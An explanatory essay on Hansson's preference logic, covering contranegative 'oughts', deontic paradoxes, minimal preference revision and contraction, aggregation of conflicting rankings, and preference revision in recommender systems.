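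Contranegativity doesn't determine how demanding an "ought" is. The simplest definition is that p ought to be if and only if not-p is bad. Hansson regards this as a rough approximation, since staying too long at a restaurant table while others wait may be bad without being forbidden. A more flexible method is to choose some state of affairs f as a threshold and let Op hold if and only if f ≥ not-p. Lowering the threshold makes the "ought" less demanding, so that it covers fewer duties.

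### Posting or burning the letter

In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out that "you ought to post the letter" seems to imply "you ought to post the letter or burn it". The inference is valid in standard deontic logic because posting the letter entails posting it or burning it.

Suppose that you ought to post a letter, that leaving it alone is worth 5 and that burning it is worth 0. On Hansson's account, a duty to post it or burn it follows if not posting it is at least as good as neither posting nor burning it. Not posting it covers both leaving it alone and burning it, so its best case is worth 5 and its worst case is worth 0. Neither posting nor burning it means leaving it alone, which is worth 5.

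The duty follows with maximax, where the comparison is 5 against 5, but not with maximin, where it is 0 against 5. The other four rules that Hansson considers for agnostic preferences also block the inference, because each takes some account of the worst case.

So contranegativity alone does not resolve the paradox. Maximax leads back to standard deontic logic. Maximin has the reverse defect, because whatever entails a duty becomes a duty itself. If you ought to visit your aunt, then you ought to visit her and step through her door with your left foot first. Contradictions become duties as well.

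In 2002 Hansson concluded that maximin, maximax and interval maximin all have clearly implausible consequences. The other three rules did better, but he found their axioms too complex, and he still lacked a theory as simple as the standard one. By 2013 he thought that doubly maximising preferences, which look at both the best and the worst case, were possibly the most plausible basis. They retain agglomeration and a limited form of necessitation, by which q ought to be if p entails q, q entails r, and both p and r ought to be.

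### When duties conflict

Hansson uses "oughts" of different strengths to analyze moral dilemmas. In one of his dialogues, a spendthrift has a large debt due today and no money. A moralist tells her she should pay. She replies that she knows her obligations and wants to know what to do, but the moralist repeats that she should pay. A weaker "ought" would answer her question by requiring her to pay as much as she can without losing her means of subsistence. The stronger "ought" remains true, and she has still failed in her duty to pay the debt.

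The same approach applies when two duties conflict. Suppose a man has promised Anne, who is pregnant with his child, to divorce his wife and marry Anne. He has also promised his wife never to leave her. Under the strict "ought", he must keep both promises, but he can't. This "ought" helps him see what he did wrong and what he may owe to the woman he disappoints. To decide what to do now, he needs a weaker "ought" that he can obey. Because Hansson rejects necessitation, the conflict doesn't also give him unrelated duties, such as a duty to flee the country.

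The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that if the two duties are equally strong, or cannot be compared, preserving one over the other is arbitrary. An arbitrary choice may make the best of a bad situation, but the reviewer doubts that it resolves the dilemma.

Where the duties are equal, contranegativity seems to rule out the arbitrary choice. If breaking one promise is exactly as bad as breaking the other, any contranegative "ought" that covers one promise must cover both. The man cannot keep both, so an "ought" that he can obey requires neither promise in particular, though it may still require him to keep at least one. Suppose that keeping either promise is worth 5 and keeping neither is worth 0. With doubly maximising preferences and "keeping neither" as the threshold, he must not break both, but the theory doesn't determine which one he keeps. This is less guidance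 than he wanted, but it doesn't rank one promise above the other. Where the duties cannot be compared, the objection is stronger, because contranegativity no longer requires the same verdict for both and nothing in the theory selects one.

Hansson's book then covers general rules, including how to apply them when they conflict and how to change them. It analyses legal relations such as rights, and compares the results with the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's classification.

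### What necessitation was good for

The same reviewer thinks Hansson rejects necessitation too quickly. If you ought to repay a loan tomorrow, and repaying it entails not spending all your money tonight, then surely you ought not to spend it all tonight. It is hard to see how you could reach that conclusion without necessitation.

Hansson's theory does yield this inference in many cases. Suppose repaying is worth 10, keeping the money but missing the payment is worth 3, and spending everything is worth 0. Failing to repay then has a best case of 3 and a worst case of 0, so it is at least as good as spending everything under all six rules. Contranegativity then implies that you ought not to spend everything. But if spending everything on a night out is worth 3 and keeping the money but missing the payment is worth 0, the inference fails under every rule except maximax. The duty to save the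 money surely shouldn't depend on how much you would enjoy spending it. Hansson could answer that the values should reflect the moral quality of the actions, as in Karen's case, but then the ranking has to contain much of what the borrower wanted to work out.

The limited form of necessitation helps a little. If you ought to repay the loan and ought not to gamble all your money away tonight, it follows that you ought not to spend it all tonight, because repaying the loan implies not spending it all, which in turn implies not gambling it all away. The limited form does not allow this conclusion to be derived from the duty to repay alone.

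The reviewer's other example is less damaging. In it, your church tells you not to fight in the army, and your state tells you to fight or perform alternative service. If you accept both duties, you should conclude that you ought to perform alternative service. Agglomeration is enough for this inference, because it combines the two duties into a duty not to fight and to perform alternative service. Since alternative service excludes fighting, that is logically equivalent to a duty to perform alternative service. All six rules preserve agglomeration, so Hansson can accept the inference.

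The reviewer also suggests that the paradoxes may only be oddities of conversation. "You ought to post the letter or burn it" might be true but misleading, because it suggests that burning the letter would be acceptable. Hansson defends the substitution of logically equivalent sentences in a similar way. Substitution implies that if John ought not to kill his wife's murderer, he ought to kill either only other people or nobody, which Hansson accepts as an unnatural way of stating the original duty. A defender of necessitation can say the same about Ross's letter and point to the loan as an example of an inference lost without the principle. Hansson can reply that the logic still works without necessitation, whereas hardly any logic would work without substitution. That reply is reasonable, but the paradoxes alone cannot then settle whether to keep necessitation, because the choice depends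 on weighing the inferences lost without it against the strange ones it allows.

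## Changing preferences and combining those of several people

A change in one preference can conflict with a person's other preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who ranks three brands of mustard A > B > C, then grows tired of A and comes to like C better. She can't add C > A to her old preferences, because A > B and B > C together imply A > C. She has to give up A > B, B > C, or both, and her new preference doesn't determine which.

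Some preferences change because beliefs do. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities will probably stop preferring it if she decides that fluoride doesn't work. In 1977 Richard Jeffrey modelled such cases by letting new information change the probabilities of possible worlds while the person's ranking of those worlds stays the same. That year George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and income, could explain even addiction and fashion. This is doubtful, according to the encyclopedia, because the formal models of belief-driven change need fairly strong assumptions. The mustard eater has learned nothing new about the brands, so it seems more natural to say that her values have changed. Hansson models this kind of change.

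### Preference states and four kinds of change

Hansson proposed his model in 1995 and returned to it in the fourth chapter of the book. It follows the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything the sentences imply. To add or remove a sentence, the theory changes the set as little as consistency allows.

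A preference state is a similar set of preference sentences, such as "A is better than B". Hansson builds it from one or more rankings, and a sentence belongs to the state only if it holds in all of them. If the rankings are A > B > C and B > A > C, the person prefers both A and B to C but has no settled preference between A and B.

The state can change in four ways:

- Revision: the person acquires a given preference.
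- Contraction: she gives up a given preference.
- Addition: a new option joins the alternative set.
- Subtraction: an option leaves the alternative set.

Subtracting an option seems easy, because the comparisons among the remaining options can stay as they were. Adding one seems harder, because the new option may not simply fit into the existing ranking. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange. Adding the orange seems to reverse her preference between an apple and nothing. We could avoid this reversal by describing the options more finely, since "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" are different actions. Under these descriptions, putting the orange in the basket replaces the first option with the second, so it isn't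 a pure case of addition.

### The smallest change

To find the smallest revision, Hansson measures the distance between two rankings by counting the comparisons that hold in one but not the other. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, applies this measure to three options. If the mustard eater must rank all three brands without ties, three rankings are consistent with C > A.

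| New ranking | Pairs reversed | Distance from A > B > C |
|---|---|---|
| C > A > B | A and C, B and C | 4 |
| B > C > A | A and C, A and B | 4 |
| C > B > A | All three | 6 |

Each reversed pair counts twice, because one comparison disappears and another takes its place. The encyclopedia contrasts C > A > B with C > B > A, but C > B > A isn't a minimal change. The closest rival to C > A > B is B > C > A. Both are at distance 4, so distance doesn't settle the choice between them. Allowing ties doesn't help, since rankings such as C > A ≡ B are at distance 5. Allowing gaps makes matters worse by adding another option at distance 4, in which she keeps only C > A and leaves B unranked, dropping three comparisons and adding one.

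Hansson therefore lets the person add to the input a set of options that may move. Preserving the comparisons among the other options takes priority, and the total distance matters only to break ties. If C may move, the result is C > A > B, the only one of the three rankings that preserves the comparison between A and B. If A may move, the result is B > C > A, the only one that preserves the comparison between B and C. Letting B move doesn't help, because the remaining pair is A and C, which has to be reversed anyway.

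Grüne-Yanoff also describes the special set as containing what should change last, which would reverse its role. But the version above fits his account of how the comparison works and agrees with the encyclopedia, where moving only C gives C > A > B.

Change can also be measured without counting pairs. Grüne-Yanoff compares Hansson's model with one by Richard Bradley, which gives each option a numerical value and doesn't favour any of the three new rankings. He tries adding a measure of similarity to Bradley's model. One possible measure adds up the changes in value. If the three places in the ranking are worth 3, 2 and 1, the total change is 4 in every case, so the complete reversal counts as no more drastic than the other two. Another measure counts the options that move. Suppose someone ranks A > B > C > D and comes to prefer C to A. She could move A to the bottom or C to the top. Either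 change moves one option, but the first reverses three pairs and the second reverses two. Grüne-Yanoff thinks pairs are the better unit, because a person's effort goes into changing her comparative judgements.

Hansson gives three reasons for keeping changes small. Working out and living with new preferences takes effort, old preferences store the results of reasoning that the person may have forgotten, and long-term plans and personal identity need some stability. These reasons are sensible but can be outweighed. In his example, a diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar, perhaps because both have a Pakistani chef, whatever changed her mind about Chinese food probably counts against both. She should then reverse all three pairs, which is the largest change in the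 table. Hansson's priorities can't express a condition such as "if A > B changes, B > C must change too".

More recent logics may handle this better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic describes "two-layer" models, which represent both preferences and the reasons behind them. In such a model, the diner's change could start with her reason, such as a new dislike of some ingredient, and the changes in how she ranks both restaurants would follow from it.

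Gaps in a person's preferences sometimes make them easier to revise. Suppose two people hold A > B and B > C, but only the second has compared A with C, and she prefers A. (This example assumes that preferences can't form cycles but needn't be transitive.) Both then come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The first person can make the last change by reversing one comparison. The second now ranks A > C > B, so she must also decide whether to give up A > C or C > B, and she can't choose between them by distance.

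### Causes that are not inputs

The model's input is a sentence stating a new preference. Starting from a sentence is often harmless for beliefs, because the new information is both the cause of the change and the input. But preferences change through hunger, habit, age and the company people keep, and none of these is a sentence about what is better than what. Another theory has to explain how these causes lead to the sentence that the model uses.

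Some causes may also never produce a suitable sentence. Suppose a friend persuades the mustard eater to worry less about consistency. Her comparisons are the same as before, but she would now tolerate a cycle that she used to correct. She has changed the requirements on her preferences, which is not one of the four operations. This limitation is serious for a psychologist who wants to predict how preferences develop, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what a new preference commits a person to, given the requirements that person accepts.

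### Giving up a preference and taking it back

Hansson defines contraction in terms of revision, since he treats giving up a preference as opening one's mind to the possibility that it doesn't hold. His operation satisfies a postulate called recovery, so a person who gives up a preference and then adopts it again returns to her original state.

Suppose someone starts with A > B, B > C and A > C, and gives up A > C. If her preferences must stay transitive, she also has to give up A > B or B > C, and perhaps both, but it is easy to doubt that she should.

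| What is left | After she adopts A > C again |
|---|---|
| A > B | A > B and A > C |
| B > C | B > C and A > C |
| Nothing | A > C |

She doesn't get all three preferences back in any of these cases, so a theory that requires recovery excludes what seems to be an ordinary sequence of changes.

Recovery is less strange given how Hansson represents preference states. We can picture his contraction as keeping her old ranking as a possibility and adding the nearest rankings in which A > C fails. Every ranking in the new state then satisfies the conditional "if A is better than C, then A > B > C". When she readopts A > C, this conditional restores everything else. In the table, she has only a list of simple comparisons and no such conditional. So recovery suits someone who suspends a preference while remembering how it fitted with the others, but not someone who has forgotten. The objection that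 a general theory should allow for both seems right.

### Algorithms and axioms

Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, work with simple lists of this kind so that a computer can revise them quickly. To give up A > C, their algorithm removes it along with one comparison for each option ranked between A and C. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of options. Grüne-Yanoff mentions a lunch menu with 23 items. If someone ranks them all and then stops preferring the first to the last, she has to drop 22 of her 253 comparisons.

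The algorithm always removes the comparisons that involve the less preferred option, which for the mustard eater is C. It drops B > C and keeps A > B, so adding C > A gives C > A > B. We would expect this answer if C is the brand that should move, but it results from an arbitrary convention. Alechina and colleagues observe that removing the comparisons with A instead would be just as small a change.

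The convention matters when a person gives up several preferences. Suppose she wants to drop both A > C and A > B. The algorithm handles them one at a time, removing A > C and B > C and then A > B, so nothing remains. It could have kept B > C by considering both removals together. The three researchers prove that finding the smallest change for a whole set of preferences is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Hansson's own operations are even harder to compute because his language includes negations, disjunctions and conditionals.

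Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, show that no single list of comparisons can represent only the two tied smallest revisions, C > A > B and B > C > A. These rankings share only C > A, and a list containing just that comparison also permits C > B > A, the most distant ranking. Haret and Wallner prove that any distance measure meeting four mild conditions has this problem. A minimal revision must then either return several answers or use information beyond distance.

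Their second method uses a ranking of the person's own comparisons by how firmly she holds them. It needs only the comparisons between neighbours in her old ranking, and it works as follows:

1. Start with the new preference and keep every old comparison that isn't part of a cycle with it.
2. Go through the old comparisons between neighbours, from the most to the least firmly held.
3. Add each one unless it would create a cycle.

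If someone ranks A > B > C > D and comes to prefer C to A, D stays at the bottom because no cycle involves it. If she holds A > B more firmly than B > C, the method adds A > B, skips B > C and gives C > A > B > D. Haret and Wallner prove that a revision rule satisfies their four axioms exactly when it behaves as if it used a ranking of comparisons by firmness. Such a ranking is a useful alternative to Hansson's priorities because a person may know that she cares more about one comparison than another without knowing which option should move, but it is more demanding because it must be complete.

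### Several rankings at once

People need to combine rankings when they plan something together, and also when one person judges the same options by several standards. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone choosing a building design may have one ranking for cost, another for sustainability and a third for looks.

Combining preferences is easy when they don't conflict, meaning that no two people have opposite strict preferences between any two options. The group can then prefer X to Y whenever at least one member does, and treat the remaining pairs as ties. If the individual rankings are complete and transitive, the combined one is too.

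Suppose Ann and Bo are choosing among three holidays. Ann ranks them X > Y > Z and Bo ranks them Y > Z > X. They agree only that Y is better than Z. The encyclopedia lists five common ways to deal with such conflicts.

One way to combine several people's preferences is to put everything on a single scale and add up the values, as cost-benefit analysis does with money. If Ann's values for X, Y and Z are 10, 9 and 0, and Bo's are 0, 10 and 5, then Y wins with 19. If Ann's are 10, 1 and 0, and Bo's are 8, 10 and 9, then X wins with 18. Each person ranks the options the same way in both cases, so the winner changes only because of the numbers, which people may dispute.

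Another option is to let conflicting preferences cancel out. X then ties with both Y and Z, although Y is still better than Z, so equal value is no longer transitive. Ann and Bo could swap Y for X and then X for Z, because each pair counts as equal, and end up with a holiday they both think is worse than the one they started with.

Majority rule treats all the rankings as equally important, which is more plausible when they come from different people than when they come from different standards, such as cost and looks. It can't settle a disagreement between two people, and adding a third may not help. If Cleo joins them and ranks the holidays Z > X > Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it has the same structure as the Christmas ornament buyer's cycle.

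People often just weigh the considerations intuitively. This is practical, but nothing ensures that they weigh them in the same way next time.

The last method is to change one of the preferences, as negotiation and discussion sometimes do. The theory of revision is useful here. Suppose Ann persuades Bo that X is better than Z. His smallest revision reverses one pair and gives Y > X > Z. He and Ann now agree that Z is worst and disagree only about X and Y. If they treat that remaining conflict as a tie, they get a usable ranking, X ≡ Y > Z, which is complete and transitive.

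### Leaving conflicts unranked

If Bo won't change his mind, they can leave the conflicting pairs unranked, so their joint ranking contains only Y > Z. This ranking is consistent and rules out Z while Y is available, but it doesn't help them choose between X and Y. It also doesn't entirely prevent the bad series of swaps, because neither swap goes against a joint preference. But leaving options unranked doesn't make them equal, so Ann and Bo have a reason to be careful before exchanging one for another.

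Alechina and colleagues discuss this rule of keeping only shared preferences. It is easy to compute and lets no single person dictate the result. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining preferences does not apply to it, because the rule doesn't need complete rankings. But it may discard many preferences. As an alternative, they consider pooling everyone's preferences, adding whatever follows by transitivity, and keeping as large a consistent part as possible.

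This goes wrong for Ann and Bo. His Z > X and her X > Y together imply Z > Y, which neither of them accepts. The pool then contains every comparison between the three holidays, and each strict ranking keeps three of them. So Z > X > Y qualifies as a minimal change, even though it contradicts their only shared preference, Y > Z. A rule of this kind would need at least a separate guarantee that it preserves unanimous preferences.

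According to the encyclopedia, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for combining a single person's partial rankings can both satisfy four seemingly plausible conditions and always give a complete and transitive overall ranking. A person may therefore rank the buildings consistently by cost, by sustainability and by looks, and still have no acceptable way to combine these into a complete and transitive ranking. Anyone who thinks rationality requires completeness has to reject one of the four conditions. Hansson can give up completeness instead, since he doesn't require it in general. Isaac Levi similarly held that people may stop deliberating and act without resolving the conflict between their values.

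### Systems that learn preferences

Hansson developed his model for human preferences, and computer scientists have linked it to artificial intelligence. Haret and Wallner present the three-option problem as one for an online streaming service. Its profile of a user ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy, but the user then reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse film. They also mention the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act as people want. A system can't learn someone's preferences all at once, so it will presumably have to revise its picture of them. Haret and Wallner's results are mathematical and weren't tested on a working system.

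Here, revision changes the service's model of the user rather than her preferences. She may always have preferred the comedy. Grüne-Yanoff's reasons for small changes are then much weaker, since correcting a profile does not threaten her identity or her plans. The service should keep an old comparison if there was good evidence for it, but a profile built from a few careless clicks may need a large revision. Haret and Wallner assume that the new information comes from an authoritative source and must be accepted. That is reasonable when the user states a preference directly, but less so when the service guesses from what she watched last night.

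The streaming service also has to display the films in some order, even where it lacks information about her preferences. It can use an arbitrary order without recording it as her preference, or it can ask her whether she still prefers the arthouse film to the biopic. If she says yes, the comedy goes first, the arthouse film second and the biopic last.
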